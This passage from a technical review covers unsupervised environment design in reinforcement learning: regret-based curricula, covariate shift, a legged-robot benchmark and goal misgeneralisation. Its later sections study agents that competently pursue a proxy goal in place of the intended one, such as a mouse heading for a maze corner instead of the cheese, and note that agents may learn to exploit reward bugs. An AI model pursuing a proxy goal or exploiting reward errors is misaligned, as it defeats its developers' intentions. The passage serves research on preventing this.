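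The lever game shows a much worse case. One of 64 levers is correct, and the agent sometimes sees which one. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1, but these become 10 and −10 when the answer is hidden. Guessing then earns about −9.7 on average, and the best return is 10, so its regret is about 19.7. An agent that always pulls a wrong lever when it can see the answer has a regret of only 2 on those levels, so it can still satisfy minimax regret. ReMiDi and robust PLR both solved about 1 in 64 of the levels with hidden answers, the best rate guessing can achieve. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agents were perfect and robust PLR's agents failed.

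The last experiment mixed walking tasks for simulated robots with levels where the robot had to guess a hidden action, for a reward of plus or minus 10,000. These are the average returns on the walking task:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Training on the lowest returns | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

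Beukman and colleagues designed all these environments to have high irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate to single out the worst levels. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

### When the teacher's odds become the agent's beliefs

ReMiDi never changes the coin flip at the junction. But suppose that after deployment the goal is on the left in nine T-mazes out of ten. A robot that always turned left would average 0.8, while the coin flip would still average 0. The coin flip makes sense only if both sides are equally likely, and the adversary made them equally likely. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which is about cooperating with unknown partners, states the general result that a minimax regret policy is also the best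 policy under the adversary's worst-case distribution.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. They illustrate it with a self-driving car on roads that may have ice the car can't see. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| Driving style | Score on dry road | Score on ice | Average with 5% icy trips | Average with 50% icy trips |
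|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| Slow | 80 | 60 | 79 | 70 |

Slow driving is better only if more than 25% of trips are icy. If the true rate is 5% and the teacher shows ice half the time, the car learns to drive slowly and scores 16 points less per trip than it would by driving fast. At a minimax regret equilibrium, the teacher would show ice on 25% of trips, whatever the true rate, because that makes the two speeds equally good. The car would drive fast a quarter of the time and average 83 points per trip at the true 5% rate.

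Bayes' rule shows when the training rate matters. After a history τ, the probability of level θ is

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) · P(τ | θ)

If the agent's history is possible on only one level, that level has probability 1 whatever its original frequency P(θ). A teacher can therefore show visible snow at any frequency, as long as it still sometimes shows dry roads. The shift in frequencies can do harm only when it affects parameters that remain uncertain given everything the agent has observed, which Jiang and colleagues call aleatoric, and only if it changes which policy is best.

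### Correcting what the agent learns

The simplest correction is to sample the hidden parameters from their true distribution and let the teacher control only the other parameters. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. With this method, the car learns how likely ice is but gets very little practice driving on it.

Their own method, SAMPLR (sample-matched PLR), lets the teacher choose icy roads and corrects the learning signal instead. At each step on a training level, it does the following:

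1. Calculate the probability of ice ahead from the true rate and from what has happened so far on this drive.
2. Put a copy of the simulator into the same physical state, and redraw the ice ahead using that probability.
3. Carry out the car's action in the copy.
4. Use the reward and next state from the copy to update the policy and estimate regret.

In the example above, a car that drives fast on one of the teacher's icy roads would now score 100 in 95% of the redraws, so it would learn that driving fast pays when there is no sign of ice. But the teacher can still put it in situations that mostly arise on icy roads, such as a slide towards the edge of the track. Formally, SAMPLR maximises

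E_{τ∼D} [Ū(π | τ)]

where D is the distribution of histories that the teacher produces and Ū is the expected return at the true odds, given the history.

Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the policy is close to the best possible by this measure on every level, including rare ones. Training at the true frequencies makes it close to the best only on average. But "best" means best given what the car can know, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a safe trip over ice the car had no reason to expect.

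SAMPLR needs a simulator that a developer can reset to any exact state, and either the true distribution of the hidden parameters or an estimate of it from real samples. The theory also assumes that the teacher gives some probability to everything that can happen in the real world. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximising teacher may put all its probability on levels with irreducible regret, so stagnation can undermine SAMPLR too.

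### Fruit and black ice

Jiang and colleagues' first test was a game in which the agent kicks its way through the locked doors of up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana gives 10 when it is correct. Always choosing the banana is best, averaging 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and its agents did worst. Domain randomisation used the true odds, but its average reward levelled off at about 1.0 because the agent struggled to get through the rooms. When the teacher controlled the rooms but not the fruit, the agent learned to choose the banana every time it finished a level. SAMPLR and naive grounding are the same method in this game, because the fruit affects only the final reward.

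The second test was car racing with invisible, frictionless ice. Each track had its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6%. After n₊ icy and n₋ clear tiles, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + n₊, 15 + n₋). If four of the first ten tiles are icy, for example, the expected rate for the rest of the track rises to 19%. These are average returns on Formula 1 circuits over ten training runs:

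| Ice rate in the test | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding under the true distribution and significantly better than every other method at ice rates of 40% and above. Under the true distribution, Beta(1, 15), only about one track in 2,100 has an ice rate above 40%. SAMPLR had an exact copy of the simulator and exact probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how well it works when the true rate has to be estimated.

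Robust PLR did badly because its agents encountered less ice in training than agents trained on random tracks. Dry tracks probably came up more often because they allow higher returns and therefore higher regret. This is the opposite of the icy-road story, where training included too much ice, so a developer can't assume that training on high-regret levels will at least make a car cautious.

### Worst case, true frequencies or both?

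An operator's best solution is often to let the agent observe what was hidden. A car with a reliable ice sensor could drive fast on dry roads and slowly on ice. In the earlier example, it would average 98 at the true rate, and its lowest score would be 60. The operator would no longer have to choose between a good average and a good worst case.

Without a sensor, the best policy depends on how often trips are icy, and the estimate of that rate may be wrong. Suppose driving fast on ice scores −2,000 because it causes a serious crash. Slow driving then has the higher average score if more than about 0.96% of trips are icy. If the operator estimates from its records that the rate is 0.5%, fast driving looks better, with an average of 89.5 compared with 79.9. If the real rate is 2%, fast driving averages 58 and slow driving 79.6. SAMPLR would train the car for whichever rate the developer supplied.

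An operator who knows only that the rate of ice is between 0.5% and 2% could apply minimax regret to the *rate*. The largest regret is then 21.6 for driving fast and 9.6 for driving slowly, so the operator would drive slowly. This seems a better use of worst-case reasoning in high-risk settings than letting an adversary decide how common ice is, because it uses what the operator knows and still allows for error.

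Recent work on driving and robotics raises the same concern. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) warns that methods which seek out collisions and failures may bias training towards worst cases without showing which training improves driving overall. In the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, the walking robots can't see the terrain ahead, so terrain is partly a hidden parameter for them. On three of the five robots, the training method that did best on random terrain was not the best on held-out terrain, so a good average on a familiar mix of terrain is not enough reason to choose a method.

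Some methods try to keep the curriculum close to real conditions when developers have only samples of them. *DRED* (2024) learns a model of the intended levels from a dataset and uses it to generate new ones. *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mixes real reference tasks into a regret-driven curriculum with a fixed probability. In simulation, its wheeled and four-legged robots had success rates 6.8% and 6.1% higher than those from the best earlier methods. But mixing only reduces the error in the curriculum's odds. If half the trips come from real roads with 5% ice and half from a teacher that puts ice on 50% of trips, the car encounters ice on 27.5% of all trips, which is still enough to make it drive slowly in the first icy-road example.

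Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, found that a curriculum can teach a wrong rule even by changing something the agent can see. In their version of Sokoban, a hidden variable sets both the colour of the box and the reward. Pushing the box to the goal gives a reward of 10 when the box is yellow and −10 when it is blue, and the box is blue three times out of four. Suppose a teacher paints every box yellow to make the task easier. The hidden variable still sets the reward, so pushing a yellow box now averages ¼ × 10 − ¾ × 10 = −5, and the agent learns never to push. Agents trained with PLR or any of three other curriculum methods failed to learn to push the yellow box.

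Li and colleagues' condition for a safe change is that, given what the agent observes and does, the change carries no further information about later rewards. Moving the box's starting position meets this condition, but repainting the box does not. A developer needs to know which variables affect which, but not how often each value occurs, so the condition requires less knowledge than SAMPLR does. But hidden ice would fail the test because it affects the reward and the car's observations don't reveal how. A developer who followed the rule strictly would have to leave the ice rate unchanged, so the car would get no extra practice on ice.

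## Are the resulting agents more robust than agents trained on random environments?

With only 12 hand-made test mazes, consistently solving one more raises an agent's average by 8 percentage points, so the choice of mazes can determine which method scores highest. CVaR on thousands of sampled levels avoids this problem but is easy to measure wrongly.

### When the worst levels are only unlucky

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 2,000 levels. No level is harder than any other, so its average success rate on the worst quarter should be 0.5. But if a researcher runs four episodes per level, the agent will fail all four on about one level in 16 and succeed only once on another quarter of them. The lowest-scoring quarter then consists of the 6.25% of all levels that scored 0 and another 18.75% that scored 0.25, which averages about 0.19. Gilewicz and colleagues got the same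 figure in a simulation.

They avoid this bias by cross-fitting. They run four episodes on every level in each of two separate passes. They use the first pass to find the worst quarter of levels and the second to score it, then swap the passes and average the two results. Bad luck in one pass doesn't carry over to the other, and in the simulation the estimate rose to 0.49. Rutherford and colleagues' fresh runs on the worst levels serve the same purpose.

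Cross-fitting can still pick the wrong levels. Suppose the true success rate is 0.25 on a quarter of the levels and 0.75 on the rest. The correct CVaR is 0.25, and scoring a single pass of four episodes would give about 0.20. Cross-fitting would give about 0.37, because some of the easier levels end up in the bottom quarter by chance. Cross-fitting can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is, though running more episodes per level reduces the error.

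### Fourteen training methods on five robots

Gilewicz and colleagues used cross-fitting in a benchmark they released in October 2026. The benchmark compares fourteen ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots: W01-TEK, built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They trained five policies per robot with each method, using different random seeds, for a total of 350 runs. Runs lasted 300 million simulation steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots. All methods used the same PPO agent, so only the terrain differed. An episode counts as a success if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance, adjusted for its size, from where it started.

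Eight parameters describe each terrain, and the team can shrink any terrain θ towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

At a difficulty of d = 0.25, for example, a 4 cm stair becomes a 1 cm stair.

Three of the fourteen methods are forms of domain randomisation. The standard one draws terrain uniformly from the full range. The other two are controls, which show how much a robot gains from gentler terrain alone, with no adaptation to its progress. One shrinks every terrain to d = 0.1, and the other gives each terrain a random difficulty between 0 and 1.

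Nine methods come from UED or adapt it: robust PLR, a version of robust PLR that scores levels by learnability, three versions of ACCEL and four of PAIRED. A tenth, another version of ACCEL, scores levels by learning progress, a measure from robotics.

The last method is a terrain curriculum that Rudin and colleagues designed for legged robots in 2021, now the usual choice in that field. The benchmark's version splits the simulated robots into 256 groups of 32. Each group trains on one type of terrain for the whole run, starting at a fairly low difficulty. The terrain becomes one step harder if at least half of the group succeeds, and one step easier if the robots cover less than half the distance they were told to. This rule is written by hand, but it adapts to the robots' progress, using only success and distance.

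The team tested every policy on random terrain at d = 0.25, d = 0.5 and full difficulty, and on a suite of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks, which no method had trained on. Five robots and four tests make 20 comparisons. In each one, the "top group" is the method with the best average and every method that isn't significantly worse.

No method was in every top group. The terrain curriculum was in 13 of the 20, ACCEL in 11 and standard domain randomisation in none. Random training at mixed difficulty was in seven, while robust PLR was in none and PAIRED in one. These are success rates in per cent, first on random terrain at d = 0.25 and then on the held-out suite:

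| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
| Random, easy only | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 |
| Terrain curriculum | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |
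| Robust PLR | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 86.3 / 55.9 | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 70.3 / 39.9 | 24.6 / 21.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 27.4 / 35.2 | 17.9 / 23.2 |

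Standard domain randomisation did badly even on random terrain at full difficulty, the same kind it trains on. On Go1, its policies crossed 3.9% of these terrains, compared with 13.2% for policies trained only at a tenth of full difficulty and 19.1% for policies trained with the terrain curriculum. A likely reason is that an untrained policy falls too soon on full-difficulty terrain to learn much from it.

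The better methods raised their averages without sacrificing performance on hard terrain. On the worst quarter of Go1's d = 0.25 terrains, the terrain curriculum's success rate was 60.9%, only slightly below its average, while standard domain randomisation's dropped to 27.4%. On every robot except Spot, every method in the top group for the worst quarter was also in the top group for the average.

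PAIRED improved on the held-out suite for all five robots when the team replaced its learned generator with ACCEL's buffer and edits but kept PAIRED's way of estimating regret. On Go2, for example, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 29.6%. This fits the earlier evidence that the learned generator is PAIRED's weak point, although the replacement also starts with easy terrain, which may explain some of the improvement.

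### How much comes from adapting to the agent?

On Go1's d = 0.25 terrain, random training scored 61.6% when limited to easy terrain and 34.9% on the full range, while the terrain curriculum scored 62.3%. On their own, these results suggest that the curriculum's whole advantage over full-range training comes from easy terrain, not from adapting to the robot.

However, this test suits the easy-terrain policies. Five of the eight parameters set how steep, high, wide or rough the features are. When parameters are drawn uniformly, all five fall in the flattest quarter of their ranges in only about one terrain in 1,000, since (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024. Standard domain randomisation therefore almost never trains on terrain as gentle as the test.

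Go1's score on the test is also limited to about 70%, because the commands include turns and even a robot that tracked them perfectly would not always travel far enough. Scores of 61.6% and 62.3% are both close to that limit, so they provide little evidence about which of the two methods is better. On the held-out suite, the easy-terrain policies scored 38.6% and the terrain curriculum's policies scored 45.8%.

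A fairer way to judge adaptation is to compare each adaptive method with random training on similar terrain. Robust PLR draws new terrain from the same full range as standard domain randomisation. The terrain curriculum uses the same kind of shrunken terrain as the mixed-difficulty control, and ACCEL draws its new terrain from the same easy generator as the easy-only control. On the held-out suite, the adaptive methods' leads in percentage points were:

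| Comparison | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR over random, full range | 2.6 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 0.3 |
| Terrain curriculum over random, mixed difficulty | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |
| ACCEL over random, easy only | 2.1 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 9.1 |

All 15 differences favour the adaptive method, though the smallest are well within the variation between runs. Adapting the training levels to the robot therefore seems to help on unfamiliar terrain. The first row is the cleanest comparison, and robust PLR achieved its leads with about a fifth less training, because it used that share of its steps to score levels. ACCEL's lead may come partly from a wider range of terrain as well as from how it chooses levels, since its edits can produce much harder terrain than any the easy generator produces.

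A better fixed mix often helped more than adaptation. Replacing the full range with mixed difficulty raised held-out success by 6.0 points on W01-TEK, 12.3 on Go1, 7.0 on Go2, 11.9 on Barkour and 1.9 on Spot. On every robot, this gain was larger than what the terrain curriculum then added. When a UED method beats only standard domain randomisation, much of its lead may therefore come from a poorly chosen baseline.

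The same caution applies to comparisons that favour random training. Agents Lab's *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* states that well-tuned domain randomisation usually beats PAIRED. In the walking benchmark, the result depends on the tuning. On the held-out suite, full-range randomisation beat PAIRED on only two of the five robots, while mixed-difficulty randomisation beat it on four.

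### Why random training sometimes keeps up

In the grid mazes where UED began, domain randomisation is a stronger baseline than the early papers suggested. *JaxUED* (2024), which introduced a library of fast UED implementations, reports that domain randomisation performs about as well as the leading UED methods in these mazes, although it did worse in earlier implementations. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from how researchers implemented the baseline.

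Rutherford and colleagues' four-robot experiments, where older UED methods did no better than domain randomisation, used JaxUED's code. *Craftax* (2024), the paper that introduced the dungeon game, used the same code to compare PLR and ACCEL with random training, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. Random training also beat both methods in Yuan and colleagues' Craftax runs, perhaps because random Craftax worlds leave a teacher little to improve.

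The difficulty of the task explains part of the disagreement. Liu and Chen compared the same methods on 1,000 random mazes and 1,000 random terrains for the two-legged walker:

| | Domain randomisation | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mazes solved | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Random walker terrains solved | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% |

In the mazes, every method's average score is close to the maximum, so random training looks nearly as good as the rest. The failure rates differ much more, and they are more useful for judging a robot that has to work in every building. Domain randomisation failed on 5.0% of the mazes, and PATH, Liu and Chen's own method, failed on 0.6%. On ten difficult hand-made mazes, PATH averaged 98%, while PLR and ACCEL averaged about 80%.

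A very hard task can also hide differences, as on full-difficulty terrain, where Go2, Barkour and Spot rarely succeeded with any method.

PATH works much like the terrain curriculum. In the mazes, it starts with an empty room and adds one to five blocks each time the agent's average return passes a threshold. If the agent doesn't master a maze after a set number of tries, PATH abandons that sequence and starts again from an empty room. A second phase uses positive value loss to decide where to train more, but the maze runs never reached it, so the maze results came from a simple rule for when to make a level harder, without any estimate of regret. For the walker, policies trained with both phases solved more random terrain than policies trained with either phase alone.

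Results also differ because researchers count training differently. Robust PLR learns only from replayed levels, so if half its episodes are replays, it needs about twice as much simulation as domain randomisation for the same number of policy updates, according to the PyPI documentation for minimax, another UED library. Liu and Chen matched the number of updates, so their comparison ignored the adaptive methods' extra simulation. Gilewicz and colleagues matched simulation steps, so ACCEL trained on 786 million of its billion steps on Go1. An adaptive method's small lead at equal updates could disappear at equal steps. In the walking benchmark, methods given equal steps also took about the same time, except PAIRED and its variants, which took almost twice as long because they train a second agent.

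The number of walls the random generator can place also matters, but its effect depends on the test. On Jiang and colleagues' hand-made mazes, random training caught up with UED when the generator could place more walls, probably because the random mazes became more like the test mazes. Rutherford and colleagues tested agents on worst-case mazes from the training generator. There, random training caught up when the generator could place fewer walls, which made both training and testing easier. So random training can keep up either because it covers the test well or because the test is too easy to show a difference.

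### How far the walking results reach

Counting how often a method makes the top group is a rough measure, because a method can get in by having highly variable results. On W01-TEK's d = 0.25 terrain, PAIRED with two-way cloning averaged 70.3% against the leader's 91.2%, but it made the top group because its five runs varied too much for the test to show that it was worse. Random training on easy terrain averaged 90.2% with very consistent runs and was left out. Gilewicz and colleagues also did not correct for testing many methods at once, so chance probably decided whether some methods made a top group.

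Spot's results differ from the other robots' in a way that is hard to interpret. All fourteen methods scored between 14.1% and 17.9% on its d = 0.25 terrain, and their ranking was unrelated to the rankings on the other four robots, or even reversed. Those four rankings agreed fairly well with one another. PAIRED with two-way cloning was the best method for Spot in all four tests, although Go2 learned almost nothing with it.

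The results also depend on the training budget and the agent. Policies for Go1 and Barkour were still improving after a billion steps, so a longer run could change how the methods rank. The learnability method only approximates SFL, because it keeps PLR's buffer and does not regularly rebuild it from a large random pool. All fourteen methods used the same PPO settings, and all the tests took place in simulation.

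UED is meant to produce agents that can cope with any solvable level, and the benchmark also tests this more directly. Gilewicz and colleagues counted a full-difficulty terrain as solvable if any policy had crossed it at least once. On those terrains, policies trained with the terrain curriculum succeeded in 44.4% of attempts with W01-TEK and 21.4% with Go1, and no other method did better on either robot.

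## Does this training make agents pursue the intended goal in new situations?

In the walking benchmark, a robot fails if it falls or doesn't get far enough. An agent can also fail in a new situation by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still ran and jumped to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin.

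Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They argue that it may be more dangerous than a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or dies. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. They define an agent's goal by its behaviour. The goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its actions look more like those of a policy optimised for some other reward than like those of an unoptimised policy.

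When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, goal misgeneralisation fell sharply. UED would be more useful if a teacher could find such levels by itself, even when they are much rarer than 2%.

### The mouse that goes to the corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, examines this possibility using a mouse in a maze. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is "go to the cheese", and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse can take the same route and earn the same reward whichever goal it pursues.

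The paper calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are C-distinguishing, because a mouse can achieve the proxy goal by going straight to the corner and staying there, without reaching the cheese.

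In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, separating levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after deployment. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Two theorems

Training never produces a perfectly optimal policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can happen when it stops within a tolerance ε of the optimum. Write V(π; Λ) for the average true return of policy π over a distribution of levels Λ, with returns between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is about training for the highest average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

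V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

So the policy looks near-optimal in training and does badly on the true goal after deployment.

For example, suppose that 1% of levels separate the goals in training and 90% do after deployment, and that the tolerance is 0.01. Suppose also that the best return in every maze is 0.95 and that a mouse heading for the corner earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere.

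| | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in training | 0.95 | 0.9405 |
| Average return after deployment | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Largest regret on any level | 0 | 0.95 |

The mouse that ignores the cheese earns a return only 0.0095 below the optimum in training, so it counts as near-optimal. But it loses nine tenths of its return after deployment.

The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it will happen. A policy that takes the mouse to the cheese also meets the tolerance, and the theorem doesn't model which of the two policies a neural network is more likely to learn.

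The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable value, then

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

for every deployment distribution over the level space. The mouse that goes to the corner is ruled out, because its largest regret is 0.95. A teacher that maximises regret gains nothing by showing this mouse cheese in the corner and gains 0.95 by putting the cheese anywhere else. It would therefore show only separating levels, however rare they were in the original distribution, and the mouse would earn nothing until it learned to go to the cheese.

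The theorem holds because the teacher could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the agent's regret there can't exceed its largest regret over all the distributions available to the teacher. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole level. A single policy can then be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If the teacher finds only levels whose regret is within δ of the largest, the bound on the agent's regret loosens from ε to ε + δ.

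The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so a developer doesn't have to guess what the agent might wrongly learn. But the same tolerance is much stricter in the second theorem than in the first. Under the first, a policy can fail completely on 1% of levels and still come within 0.01 of the best average, whereas the second requires regret within 0.01 of zero, which leaves no room for failure on any level. The paper's appendix proves that, in fully observed environments, a policy is within ε of optimal under every possible distribution if and only if it meets the minimax regret condition. This condition is therefore the right one to aim for, but most of the difficulty is in training a policy that meets it.

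When the agent observes only part of its environment, the guarantee weakens by the gap between the irreducible regret of the worst levels and that of the deployment levels. In Beukman and colleagues' T-mazes, where the agent can't see which way to turn, every policy has a maximum regret of at least 1. If the agent is then deployed only in ordinary mazes where the reward is at most 0.9, the gap of 1 exceeds the highest possible reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest addressing this with Beukman and colleagues' refinement.

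### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the argument in three grid worlds of 13 by 13 cells. The mouse could see the whole grid, and a randomly chosen quarter of the cells were walls.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Separating levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese anywhere in the maze |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish placed separately |
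| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | ten keys and three chests |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key. The ordinary training levels had three keys and ten chests, so it was worth picking up every key. In a level with ten keys and three chests, a mouse that still collects every key wastes time.

The team varied the share of separating levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They compared domain randomisation with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They ran each regret-based method in two versions, one that estimated regret as the highest return ever seen on a level minus the agent's current average, and one that calculated the best possible return exactly. In Keys and Chests, the exact calculation meant checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for every level. The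 final tests used only the separating generator.

Domain randomisation misgeneralised in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels separated the goals. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods generally generalised correctly at lower rates. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned to go to the cheese when 1% of levels separated the goals, and some did so at still lower rates. ACCEL with exact regret was robust at every positive rate in all three tasks.

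Going by the paper's training settings, ACCEL would have drawn about 1.6 million random levels during a run in either cheese task. At the lowest rate, only about 16 of them would have come from the separating generator. But ACCEL can keep such a level and fill its buffer with edited copies. The edits in these runs moved walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so a copy of a separating level usually separated the goals too.

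The team also checked that the failing agents had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn. In the two cheese tasks, agents trained with every method earned high returns on ordinary levels. On separating levels, the agents with low true returns often reached the corner or the dish instead. The evidence is less direct in Keys and Chests, where the team could report only how many keys the mouse was carrying.

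Regret-based training took about twice as long as domain randomisation because of the extra runs that score levels. In Cheese on a Dish, when one level in 1,000 separated the goals, agents trained with domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce the tolerance. When such levels were rarer, domain randomisation still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million, so the extra computing time can't explain their whole advantage.

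Training on levels selected for the lowest return failed. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of buffered levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

Agents that did well on average could still fail in particular situations. The team tested one trained agent from each setting in a single maze with 122 different cheese positions. The better methods produced agents that handled more of these positions, but some agents regularly failed to collect the cheese in certain places. A fully trained minimax regret policy would not have this problem.

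### Which wrong goal an agent learns

The thresholds also depend heavily on details of the setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input consisted of several grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The team marked the cheese on one grid and the dish on six identical grids, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they marked the dish on only one grid, all the methods became fairly robust, even with few separating levels. Adding grids made domain randomisation much more likely to misgeneralise but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Thresholds such as 1% or 10%, like Langosco and colleagues' 2%, are therefore each specific to one task and one way of presenting it.

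*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied these tendencies more systematically. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained in a second stage on a second target, which sometimes matched the first. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects that agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

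In these experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is hard to predict from the task alone which feature an agent will learn to pursue. This is an argument for a regret-maximising teacher, which doesn't need that prediction because it only has to find levels where the agent does worse than it could.

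### Can the teacher find the right levels?

The argument assumes that the level space contains separating levels the teacher can reach, that the reward is correct in those levels, and that the teacher estimates regret well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with each assumption.

If no training level separates the goals, a mouse that goes to the corner has zero regret on every level, so the teacher has no high-regret level to find. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general version. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ greatly elsewhere. A training method that may return any capable agent that does well in training can then return one that pursues the wrong goal.

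In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn ordinary levels into separating ones, so ACCEL also misgeneralised when the training distribution contained no separating levels. The team then added edits that moved the cheese to a random place or swapped the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL filled its buffer with separating levels even when the random generator produced none. But a designer who thought to let the editor move the cheese could also let the random generator move it, and domain randomisation would then work too. The regret-based teacher has an advantage over domain randomisation when the designer includes a parameter but the generator rarely gives it the values that matter.

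Partial variation in the training levels sometimes helps. In one experiment, the separating levels had cheese only in a region around the corner, while the test levels had it anywhere. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods increased the share of separating levels and sometimes produced agents that found cheese outside the region. The second theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the training levels didn't include those positions.

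The assumption about the reward is easy to satisfy in a grid, where a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. But suppose a developer who had only seen cheese in the corner wrote a reward for reaching the corner. Regret would then measure failure to reach the corner, and training would teach the proxy goal. Reward errors are most likely in rare situations that the developer never considered, and a regret-maximising teacher searches for rare situations. If a bug in the reward function gives high reward in a rare level, the agent's regret there is high until it learns to exploit the bug. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for safe behaviour despite the uncertainty.

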